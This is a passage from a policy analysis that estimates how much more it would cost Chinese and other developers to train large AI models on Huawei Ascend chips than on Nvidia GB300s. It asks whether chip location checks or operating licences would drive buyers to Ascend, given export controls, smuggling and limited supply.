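measured in chips that never stop, where N is the number of chips. At 50,000 chips, this gives the base case's 69% productive time. However large N becomes, the output never exceeds that of 110,000 uninterrupted chips, while a four-month run needs 292,000. More hardware can't solve this. Engineers would have to make failures rarer, restart faster or let the rest of the cluster continue when one part stops. Nvidia users face the same arithmetic, but with 63,000 chips they meet it much later.

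The shortage is worse when all of the developer's computing is counted. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were a tenth of that computing, and all of it had to run on 950DTs as slowly as pre-training does, the developer would need 1.4 million chips for a year. If the run were a fifth, the developer would need 700,000. The equivalent numbers for GB300s are about 210,000 and 100,000.

### Which inputs matter most

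The next table varies one input at a time from the base case of 3.7 for a K3-scale run. MFU ranges from the Shenzhen team's untuned baseline to the highest value a tuned cluster can probably reach.

| Input | Unfavourable to Ascend | Favourable to Ascend | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU on Ascend | 11.67% | 35% | 9.5 to 3.2 |
| Productive time on Ascend | 40% | 75% | 6.3 to 3.4 |
| Price of a 950DT | $37,300 | $10,000 | 5.6 to 2.6 |
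| Share of peak that GB300s deliver | 44% | 21% | 5.4 to 2.5 |
| Electricity price per kWh | $0.16 | $0.04 | 3.8 to 3.6 |

MFU has the largest effect on the cost of a run, but it probably varies by only a few percentage points among developers who have tuned their software. For them, the price of the chip matters most. Electricity has very little effect on the total.

When supply is the limit, MFU and productive time matter more than the price of an Ascend, because they change how many chips a run needs and the price does not. With Cunningham's full range of 33 to 146 days for the K3-scale run, a four-month run at Grok 4's scale would need from 290,000 to 1.3 million 950DTs. Training in FP8 could matter as much. If the 950DT delivered the same share of its FP8 peak as of its BF16 peak, the base case would drop from 425,000 chips to about 235,000. Nvidia users could switch to FP8 too, so the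 cost ratio would hardly change, but the run would fit within a year of Huawei's output.

The ratio is 36 when all four of the large inputs are set against Ascend and 1.4 when all four are set in its favour. Neither combination is likely. The price of $10,000 is hard to believe given September's quotes, and a developer with an MFU of 12% would probably fix the software before committing 50,000 chips. For a competent team buying new chips, most plausible ratios fall between three and six.

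### The penalty as delay

A developer who can't or won't pay the penalty can wait until the same result becomes cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a constant factor each year, then

months of delay = 12 × ln(penalty) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Most of the fall comes from better algorithms. Longterm Wiki, a secondary reference site, reports that they halve the compute required every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Chips improve more slowly. Their computing performance per dollar rises by 37% a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*.

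| Source of savings | Months to offset 3× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, halving every 5 months | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| Algorithms, halving every 8 months | 13 | 19 | 27 |
| Algorithms, halving every 14 months | 22 | 33 | 47 |
| Chips alone, 37% a year | 42 | 61 | 88 |
| Algorithms (8 months) and chips together | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Under the central estimates, a threefold cost penalty means a delay of ten months, and a tenfold penalty means a delay of twenty. The delay grows much more slowly than the penalty, so if the cost ratio is wrong by a factor of two, the delay changes by only about six months.

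The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than it appears in the table. Longterm Wiki also reports that the cost of training to equal performance falls tenfold a year. Halving every eight months amounts to a factor of 2.8 a year, or 3.9 with better chips, so the tenfold figure must either include other savings or be too high. If it were right, even a tenfold penalty would disappear in a year.

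Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, its model of a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). At that rate, algorithms alone would offset a threefold penalty in 14 months and a fivefold one in 21, slightly slower than the central estimate. The figure is the company's claim about its own model. Tom's Hardware credits the gain to two changes in architecture, while GenAI Assembling attributes part of it to better training methods.

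Some of these gains may not fully carry over to Ascend. One of K3's changes bounded certain values so that the calculation could run on a GPU's fastest circuits. The equivalent Ascend kernel would need its own tuning, and sparse attention has already lost part of its advantage on the 910C for similar reasons. The slower rows of the table are therefore safer estimates for Ascend users.

The 37% for chips is probably too optimistic for Ascend buyers in the short run. The 950DT rose in price during 2026 with no change to the chip, so improvement in price-performance depends on the memory shortage easing. Power efficiency also improves slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found gains of 34% a year in systems up to March 2025. At that rate, it takes almost five years to offset a fourfold disadvantage in energy.

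A developer that wants a model as good as K3 can wait a year or so and then train it on Ascends for roughly what it costs on GB300s today. Waiting doesn't help a developer competing with Nvidia users, because they get the better algorithms too. Epoch AI also points out that labs with plenty of compute copy ideas from labs with less as readily as the other way round. For a developer in that position, the penalty is better measured against the growth of frontier training. At fivefold growth a year, a developer that spends as much as its rivals but gets a third of the compute trains at the scale they reached eight months earlier. The lag is a year with a fifth of the compute and 17 months with a tenth.

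Slower chips also delay research. If the final run were a fifth of the K3-scale programme, the whole programme would take about 245 days on 50,000 950DTs and about 36 days on 50,000 GB300s. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so a developer can't recover all of this time by buying more chips and running experiments side by side.

For a frontier run, the wait for hardware may be longer than any of these delays. Huawei would need about 16 months at its 2026 rate to make the 425,000 950DTs for a run the size of Grok 4, even if it sold them all to one customer.

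## How large a penalty would change a decision

Extra cost and delay deter a developer only if they outweigh what it gains by escaping the mechanism. Suppose a trained model is worth V to the developer, and training it on covered chips costs C. On uncovered chips the same training costs E more, and the delay costs a further D. The mechanism on covered chips imposes a burden, M. The developer has three options:

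| Option | Net value to the developer |
|---|---|
| Train on covered chips | V − C − M |
| Train on uncovered chips | V − C − E − D |
| Give up the run | 0 |

It switches to uncovered chips only if that option beats both of the others:

E + D < M and E + D < V − C

The deterrence threshold is therefore the smaller of M and V − C. Neither depends on the quality of Huawei's chips, so the same hardware gap can deter one developer but not another.

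For a run the size of Kimi K3's, E is $41 million if 950DTs are priced at $20,000 and $70 million at September's quoted price. D is harder to estimate. Moonshot has warned that losing overseas computing capacity could stretch its major release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If each model stays in use until the next one replaces it, its average age would rise from three months to six. If each of those three extra months costs the developer $10 million, an invented figure, D is $30 million and the total penalty is $71 million to $100 million. Moonshot was describing a loss of capacity, so a developer with plenty of Ascends might lose less time.

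The burden of the mechanism also has two parts:

M = c + p × B

Here c is the routine cost of complying, p is the chance that the mechanism limits or stops something the developer wants to do, and B is the loss if that happens. A location check and an operating licence differ mainly in p.

### A location check

Answering an occasional ping has almost no effect on a training run. If fees and staff cost $200 per chip per year, compliance would add about $0.2 million to a K3-scale run on 7,400 GB300s for 49 days, while switching to Ascend would cost at least $41 million. A lawful user would have no reason to switch unless uncovered chips came within roughly 1% of Nvidia's cost, a ratio of about 1.01.

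Some lawful buyers may put a higher value on avoiding the check. A military customer may not want a foreign company to know where its computers are, and any buyer may fear that a later law will turn the check into a remote off switch. But an Ascend 950DT cluster costs nearly four times as much to build as an Nvidia GB300 cluster that trains at the same speed, so a buyer who lost the whole Nvidia cluster could replace it twice and still have spent less. Fear of a shutdown justifies switching to Ascend only if the buyer expects that a shutdown would also prevent it from buying replacements, or would come when any interruption would be ruinous.

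A buyer whose chips were diverted can't accept the mechanism, because the check would expose the diversion. That buyer must either train on uncovered chips or not train at all, so the threshold rises to V − C, the full value of the model minus what the run would have cost on Nvidia hardware. For a valuable model, this could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A licence to run

A licence that can limit or stop a run, like the one Representative Foster proposes for 2027, gives lawful developers a reason to leave mandated chips as well. If routine costs are small, a developer is indifferent between the two kinds of chip when p equals the penalty divided by B. The next table gives this break-even value of p for a K3-scale run.

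| Loss if the licence stops the run | Penalty of $41 million | $71 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 41% | 71% | 100% |
| $500 million | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| $2 billion | 2% | 4% | 5% |

At the middle penalty, a developer with $500 million at stake would switch if it saw more than about a one-in-seven chance of refusal. With $2 billion at stake, a 4% chance would be enough. The decision depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, so a vague licensing standard can drive away applicants whom the regulator would have approved.

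Delay, like uncertainty, can make a licence cost more than the $71 million penalty. If each month of delay costs $10 million, this happens when the regulator takes more than seven months to issue the licence, even if it always grants it.

The threshold is a sum of money, so it translates into a higher cost ratio for cheaper runs. Suppose M is $100 million and there is no delay. A developer would move a run that costs $15 million on Nvidia chips to Ascend at any cost ratio below 7.7, provided the model was worth the money, but would move a $300 million run only at a ratio below 1.33. The hardware gap therefore does least to prevent switching for smaller runs, and exempting them from the licence would remove the motive to switch.

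### Size of the penalty

The argument that the hardware gap will deter switching has four premises:

1. The penalty is large.
2. It lasts.
3. The actor cares about cost or speed.
4. No cheaper escape exists.

For a developer buying new chips, the first is well supported. Most plausible cost ratios fall between three and six, and a run the size of Grok 4's would need more 950DTs than Huawei makes in a year. Other Chinese chip designers are unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders since the United States tightened its rules in November.

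The ratio assumes that the developer could buy Nvidia chips at Nvidia's price, but many developers rent. In the United States, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). At $7.19, the K3-scale run would cost $63 million. On 950DTs that the developer owned, it would cost $65 million to $99 million, including a sixth for interest, maintenance and staff. The ratio falls to between 1.0 and 1.6 because the owner of the Nvidia chips charges a scarcity price and keeps most of the saving from using them.

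That comparison understates Ascend's penalty for two reasons. A company renting out Ascends would add its own margin, and a tenant who signs for thousands of chips over several years usually pays less than the quoted hourly rate. At half that rate, the ratio would be 2.1 to 3.1. Rents were also falling outside China, which increases the penalty further. The penalty remains, but it is smaller for tenants in a tight market than the purchase prices suggest.

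The gap is also smaller for a developer whose only alternative is an older Nvidia chip. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. That makes the H100 about 1.7 times as fast, a much smaller lead than the GB300's.

### How long the penalty lasts

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's lag of three to four years will last until at least 2030. Huawei's main plan for closing it after that is LogicFolding, which it intends as a way around export controls. The technique stacks layers of processor circuits so that more transistors fit into the same area. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, but Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly use stacked circuits in 2028, and with a finer manufacturing process. Epoch AI puts Feynman above 500 million transistors per square millimetre, counting two layers, and an unstacked Ascend on SMIC's next process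 at 137 million.

Software could improve faster than the chips. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese labs train on Ascend and report the bottlenecks they find to Huawei, which then fixes the software and adapts its next chip. Because many Chinese labs already publish their models, they may share more with Huawei than secretive Western firms share with Nvidia.

The loop could close only part of the cost gap. In the base case a 950DT delivers about 21% of its peak, against about 36% for Meta's H100s when they trained Llama 3. If Huawei improved its software and reliability enough to reach 36%, and Nvidia's software and reliability didn't improve, the cost ratio for a K3-scale run would fall from 3.7 to about 2.1. The rest of the gap comes from the chips and their prices, which better software can't change. A ratio of 2.1 would still deter a lawful user facing a location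 check, but it would cut E from $41 million to about $17 million, which would lower the risk of refusal that a developer would tolerate under a licence.

### Actors who accept the cost

Companies care about speed. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November restrictions that "it sets everyone back in China", and Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. A government may instead want an industry that no foreign power can shut down, and so may accept a higher price and order its companies to pay it.

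Beijing's willingness to accept a performance penalty has varied. China has supported domestic chips with energy subsidies, investment and compulsory deployments, but it had to withdraw demands that companies use them for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. The penalty was evidently too high even for a government committed to self-reliance. But *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips equal about two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in peak compute.

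McGuire argued in 2025 that China's refusal of the H20, an earlier and weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. Its refusal of the H200s may be one too, which would make it weak evidence of how much compute Beijing would give up permanently. But a state that can hold back so many chips during a shortage doesn't weigh costs as a company would. The premise is therefore sound for firms that compete on their models but weak for projects that a government directs and pays for.

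### Cheaper escapes

Using Ascend is only one way to avoid the restrictions of a mandated chip mechanism. A developer might also use Nvidia chips sold before the mandate, rent capacity abroad or buy smuggled chips. If any of these options costs less than Ascend, developers will use it first, and the Ascend penalty will not deter anyone.

All three sources have been large. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If every one were a B300 in a system drawing 2.1 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 700,000 chips, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Older chips do less work per megawatt, so the true figure is probably lower, but the stock is comparable to the roughly 1.6 million that Huawei has shipped in three years.

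Rented capacity was growing faster. One analyst whom Kok and colleagues cite puts overseas data centres at about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this capacity would rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. The increase would have been twice Huawei's 2026 output. In one of the larger deals, Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asia, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026).

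The US government has since moved to close this route without waiting for Congress. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of restricted computing power. Data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users, and sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and suggests that Chinese laboratories may start training at home and running finished models abroad. Training,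 the stage at which Ascend is weakest, would then move onto Chinese chips.

Older Nvidia chips are the hardest of the three for a mandate to reach, and their value has risen accordingly. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, tripled in price in China and were selling for up to $82,000 by June 2026. Chips below the export thresholds are another partial substitute. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's upcoming RTX Pro 5500 workstation processors, although cards of this type suit simpler work than frontier training.

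The case for deterrence therefore depends on several policies working at once. A location check may expose diverted chips, but it does not address tenants in declared data centres or unmonitored A100s already in China. The stock of A100s does shrink as chips fail, and each year it provides a smaller share of the compute a frontier run needs.

### What buyers in China pay for Nvidia chips

Smuggled chips used to be the cheapest of these options. Around the end of 2025, a server with B300s cost about 4 million yuan ($600,000) in China, and the price more than doubled within six months, dealers told the Financial Times, as cited in TechNews's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). 方 reports that it had reached $3 million by early December. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US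 level.

A $3 million server with eight chips works out to $375,000 per chip. The next table applies these prices to the K3-scale run and adds one sixth to owners' costs, as in the rental comparison.

| Source of chips | Cost of a K3-scale run |
|---|---|
| GB300s bought openly | $18 million |
| B300s rented at the US rate | $63 million |
| 950DTs at $20,000 | $65 million |
| 950DTs at $37,300 | $99 million |
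| B300s at $3 million a server | $116 million |
| B300s at $3.4 million a server | $130 million |

At these prices, smuggled Nvidia chips cost 17% to 31% more than Ascends for the same pre-training, even at the 950DT's September price and not counting the risks of smuggling. Speed explains even less of the markup for inference, where a B300 does the work of only about three 950DTs, which would together cost $112,000.

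Buyers pay high prices for Nvidia servers partly because domestic chips are hard to get. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest ones. Switching software is also difficult. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* compares leaving CUDA to rebuilding part of a factory, so a laboratory that needs a few more servers for existing work will pay heavily to avoid converting its code. The quoted prices may overstate what most buyers pay, because the market is small. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out and that customers who wanted immediate delivery had to take H200s, H100s or A100s.

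Developers' choices are consistent with the prices. In 2025, Chinese suppliers held 41% of China's AI server market and Nvidia held 55%, down from the 95% that Nvidia claims it held in 2022. By July 2026 the Chinese share had passed half, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, also says that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips (China Money Network, 2026, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*). But a growing number of laboratories are trying domestic chips for earlier phases of training (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*), and Meituan has pre-trained a very large model on them.

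All this is evidence that buyers prefer Nvidia, but it doesn't establish a deterrence threshold. Neither the chips on China's grey market nor Ascends carry a compulsory mechanism. A buyer who pays $3 million for a server values Nvidia's speed, software and immediate delivery at least that highly, so the price is evidence about E + D, the cost of going without Nvidia. It is not evidence about M, because the buyer never had the option of a cheaper Nvidia chip with a mechanism attached. Observing a threshold would require buyers who could choose freely between a covered Nvidia chip and an uncovered Ascend, and data on how many switched as the mechanism became more intrusive.

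Chinese developers may eventually face that choice. According to 方, President Trump has said that the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once newer hardware is out. If those chips carried a location check, sales would show how much Chinese buyers disliked it, provided Beijing let them buy the chips.

The November rule sharply raised the burden of using Nvidia chips, so the reaction to it is the closest thing to a test so far. Sources told Reuters that Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access altogether. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting part of their spending. But sources also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba says it may lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. Companies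 are therefore giving up or postponing some of the work they would have done on Nvidia chips instead of moving it to Ascend. Removing access is much harsher than requiring a location check, so the episode suggests how buyers behave when M is very high but gives little evidence of where the threshold lies.

### Lost sales and Huawei's progress

A mandate could also reduce the penalty that deters buyers from switching to Ascend. If buyers left Nvidia because of the mandate, Huawei would gain revenue, customers and engineering experience, which might make later Ascend chips more competitive. Jensen Huang has long made this argument against export controls. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants".

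McGuire replies that Huawei has more demand than it has the production capacity to meet. Recent figures support him. China is on course to have 3.5 million domestically designed AI chips in 2026, about a million of them made abroad, while estimated demand is more than five million. An additional customer would therefore mostly take chips from other buyers.

McGuire makes the same point about the Gulf, the market that a US mandate would affect most. In 2025 the United States planned to sell 35,000 GB300s to the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that they had as much processing power as half of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. To fill that one order, Huawei would have had to cut deeply into supplies for its Chinese customers.

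Extra demand can still help Huawei by raising prices. Huawei forecast $12 billion of AI chip revenue for 2026, and a 20% increase on that would bring in another $2.4 billion, which it could spend on its own factories or on securing memory. Export controls on chipmaking equipment limit what that money can buy, so Huawei may need years to turn it into higher output.

The mix of customers may matter sooner than their number. Suppose a licence drove several experienced training teams to Ascend, and they outbid companies that wanted the chips for inference. Huawei would not sell more chips, but more of them would go to users who find the faults that affect large training runs. A developer that had already paid to convert its software might also stay with Ascend even if Washington later relaxed the licence.

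How much of this to blame on a mandate again depends on M. A location check burdens lawful users so little that few would leave, and Huawei would gain almost nothing from them. In China, export controls and Beijing's policy have already given Huawei most of the sales it can supply. China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but a new mandate can't drive away customers Nvidia has already lost. An intrusive licence could drive away buyers in the Gulf, South-East Asia or Europe, who can still buy from Nvidia today.

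The risk also grows with time. Epoch AI expects memory to constrain Huawei less by 2028, and once Huawei can fill more orders, each customer that leaves Nvidia will add to Huawei's output. If the Chip Security Act's stronger mechanisms don't arrive until four years after enactment, Huawei will have more chips to sell by then, and the first Ascends with stacked circuits should be reaching the market.

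## Which actors could absorb the penalty

Wanting to leave covered chips is not enough: an actor also has to be able to. Absorbing the penalty takes four things at once:

- money for training that costs three to six times as much;
- an allocation of chips from Huawei, which can't fill all its orders;
- engineers who can make the chips work, whether the actor's own or Huawei's;
- freedom from legal or commercial punishment for using them.

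A developer with enough money can hire engineers and, if its order is modest, pay for a better place in Huawei's queue, but it can't buy chips that Huawei hasn't made or lift a US prohibition.

### The legal risk of using an Ascend

The US position on Ascend comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, reasons in four steps:

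1. US rules reach a foreign chip if its designer used certain US software, or if its factory used equipment derived from US technology. One or both is probably true of every advanced Chinese AI chip.
2. Huawei therefore probably needed a US licence to send its designs to a factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. If nobody obtained those licences, the chips are the product of a violation.
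4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. According to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), the Bureau gave every company that awareness by publishing its warning. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, compares the guidance to the Bureau's 2022 list of aircraft that had flown into Russia. Once that list was published, anyone who serviced a listed aircraft could no longer claim not to know.

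The penalties can include fines, prison and loss of export privileges, and they apply to companies inside and outside the United States. The only exception is for taking a chip apart or testing it to find out what it can do. A Western laboratory may therefore test an Ascend but not train a model on it.

The Bureau named the 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples, and its guidance applies to any Chinese chip above the export-control threshold. The main threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800, and the 950 series, which came later, scores about 8,000.

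Officials have read the prohibition broadly in meetings with industry. According to Lichtenbaum, they would object to a company supplying a part for someone else to build into an Ascend server, or updating software that supports the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, because such a supplier handles its own product and not the chip made in violation. But few companies will want to be the test case, so a buyer outside China may struggle to get Western suppliers to support the rest of its data centre.

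For most AI developers, losing export privileges would be worse than a fine, because it would cut them off from Nvidia. How much the threat deters an actor depends on how much US technology it still receives. US and allied laboratories rely on US technology for nearly all their computing. They have the money and engineers to move a training run to Ascend, but doing so would put all their other runs at risk. Huawei also couldn't supply them, because finishing a run the size of Grok 4's in four months would take more Ascend 950DTs than Huawei makes in a year.

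European laboratories might dislike a US licence to operate enough to pay three or four times as much for training, but Ascend isn't available to them while Washington enforces the guidance. In practice, they can comply, use chips they already own or give up the run. This weakens the worry that an intrusive licence would drive them to Ascend.

### The Chinese state and its telecom operators

Within China the guidance has much less force, because to enforce it Washington would have to punish customers across the whole economy. The three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, have little left to lose in the United States, where the New York Stock Exchange delisted all three in 2021. They also have money. China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan, about $5 billion, on computing in 2025. China Telecom's engineers have already trained several generations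 of models on Ascend with Huawei's help.

The state's greatest advantage is that it can decide who gets scarce chips. If it gave one project all of Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 950DTs, the project could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in a little over five months. Every other Chinese developer would then get none, including DeepSeek, which wants half of them. The state could therefore absorb the penalty for one frontier run, but the rest of its AI industry would get less done.

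Chinese policy also moves part of the penalty from developers to the public. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips, after technology companies complained about running costs. A training run the size of Kimi K3's costs $56 million on 950DTs, of which electricity and cooling account for $8.6 million. Halving that part would save $4.3 million, only about a tenth of the penalty, and lower the cost ratio from 3.7 to 3.4.

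Paying for the hardware has a much larger effect. If a local government built an Ascend data centre and charged developers only for electricity, the K3-scale run would cost its developer $8.6 million, less than the $15 million it would cost on GB300s. The government would pay the rest of the $56 million.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. A developer who rents from such a centre can't choose Nvidia at any price, so the cost ratio doesn't affect which chips it uses there.

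Private companies face looser pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, and wants domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. Companies could still train on good chips by renting them abroad, until the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted that too. A Chinese company that obeys both governments now has few places to train a large model on new Nvidia chips. This makes the penalty harder to avoid, but it also gives the company less reason to fear US punishment for using Ascend.

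### ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan

China's largest internet companies can easily pay an extra $41 million to $70 million for a K3-scale run. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned about $23 billion of capital spending for 2026. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would cost 12% of that budget at the price Huawei was quoting in September. Alibaba announced a plan in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

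They are also near the front of the queue for Ascend chips. Huawei based its 2026 revenue forecast on orders from firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. But JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months from starting a wafer to delivering a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Even a favoured customer that needs chips from newly started wafers would therefore have to plan its switch from Nvidia about eight months ahead.

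According to Cunningham, ByteDance has signed a $7 billion agreement with the memory maker CXMT, which already had a long-term deal with Tencent. These contracts may cover ordinary server memory more than HBM, but they show how a rich buyer can secure scarce components before smaller developers can bid.

Alibaba could avoid the wait for Huawei's chips by using chips from its own design arm, T-Head, but the November rule makes this harder. Contract chipmakers must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule leaves them fewer ways to prove otherwise. As Chinese designers lose access to foreign factories, more of them compete with Huawei for manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

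The internet companies do have more to lose than the telecom operators, because they use US chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located. The November rule extends the restriction to rented chips once a data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals roughly 760 H100s or 220 B300s:

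12,000,000 ÷ (989 TFLOPS × 16 bits) ≈ 760

12,000,000 ÷ (13,500 TFLOPS × 4 bits) ≈ 220

Splitting the work between sites doesn't help, because the rule counts data centres together if they share workloads. At the speed assumed for a well-run cluster, 220 B300s would take more than four years to pre-train K3. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips without a licence for experiments and small models, but not for a large training run.

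The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that users see. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all run such systems on a large scale. They could keep running them for foreign users on Nvidia chips abroad and reserve their Ascend chips for language models. A company that only makes language models doesn't have this option.

Meituan is smaller, but it showed that it can absorb the penalty when it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. At the speed of that run, the same cluster would need about 12 weeks to pre-train K3. Meituan also spent years preparing its software. A company starting now would have to do that work while its rivals kept training.

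### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu

The specialist model developers have engineers as good as anyone's, but their funding and chip supplies vary widely. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends would take about five months to pre-train K3 if the chips were all 950DTs and did nothing else. If that final run were a fifth of the whole programme, the programme would take just over two years. The chips are also already in use, and Cunningham estimates that a fleet of this size could serve DeepSeek's current users and handle much of its post-training, which would leave little capacity for a new base model.

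The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia would change this. On paper, they could finish the K3-scale programme in 11 weeks, but the chips alone would cost between $3.2 billion and $6 billion. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. DeepSeek paused a planned fundraising round in July after the transcript of its founder's talk with investors leaked. Unless it has other money, the order depends on new investors, a lender or a company that buys the chips and rents them out. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models, so training on them would also mean turning away users.

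Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in a round that valued it at $35 billion, according to Cunningham. Buying and housing 50,000 950DTs would use up 54% to 80% of that sum. Renting them for a K3-scale programme would cost about $281 million before the owner's profit, or 8% of the sum. Moonshot could afford the penalty much more easily by renting than by buying. It would still need to find an owner with tens of thousands of Ascends to spare, and buyers wait more than a year for the latest ones.

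Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has the least room in its budget. The same $281 million is 1.3 times what the company spent on all its research computing in the year to mid-2025, and about half of the $558 million it raised by going public in Hong Kong in January 2026. But Zhipu has less to fear from the United States than its rivals do, because the Commerce Department already put it on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in January 2025. Zhipu has also trained an image generator, GLM-Image, on Ascend, so it has some experience with the chips.

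Developers like these have so far avoided the penalty where they could. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. An actor that could absorb the penalty of training on Ascend may still put a high value on avoiding it.

### Buyers in the Gulf, Malaysia and Egypt

Gulf states have the money and electricity to absorb the penalty. But to match the 35,000 GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, they would need 280,000 to 350,000 950DTs for pre-training, about as many as Huawei will make this year. In 2025 Huawei offered Gulf and South-East Asian buyers a couple of thousand chips of its second-best model because it couldn't make enough of the better 910C, according to Stan (2026) in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. A Gulf state that bought those chips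 could lose access to far more computing power from Nvidia than it gained from Huawei.

Malaysia is closer to choosing Ascend. In May 2025 a deputy minister said Ascend chips would power a national AI programme. Her office later withdrew the remark, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) it had sold no Ascends in the country. By September 2026 the government was leaning towards Huawei for a sovereign AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked operator Telekom Malaysia would run it. Officials had not announced a decision, according to Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026).

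If Malaysia spent the entire budget on CloudMatrix systems at the reported Chinese price, it would get about 23,000 Ascend 910C chips, enough to pre-train K3 in two and a half months. It would actually get fewer, because the budget also has to cover buildings, staff and software. The project is meant to keep government data inside the country, which mainly requires running and adapting models, and Malaysia would avoid most of the training penalty if it didn't train a large one.

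The November rule gives Malaysia reasons both for and against using Ascend. Most exports of advanced US chips to the country now need a licence, although US-owned companies there are exempt if exporters report the sales. This makes Nvidia chips harder for Malaysian firms to buy and Ascend more attractive. But Malaysia needs Washington's goodwill to get those licences, and the Bureau has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the Malaysian government has publicly promised not to let anyone use the country to get around export controls.

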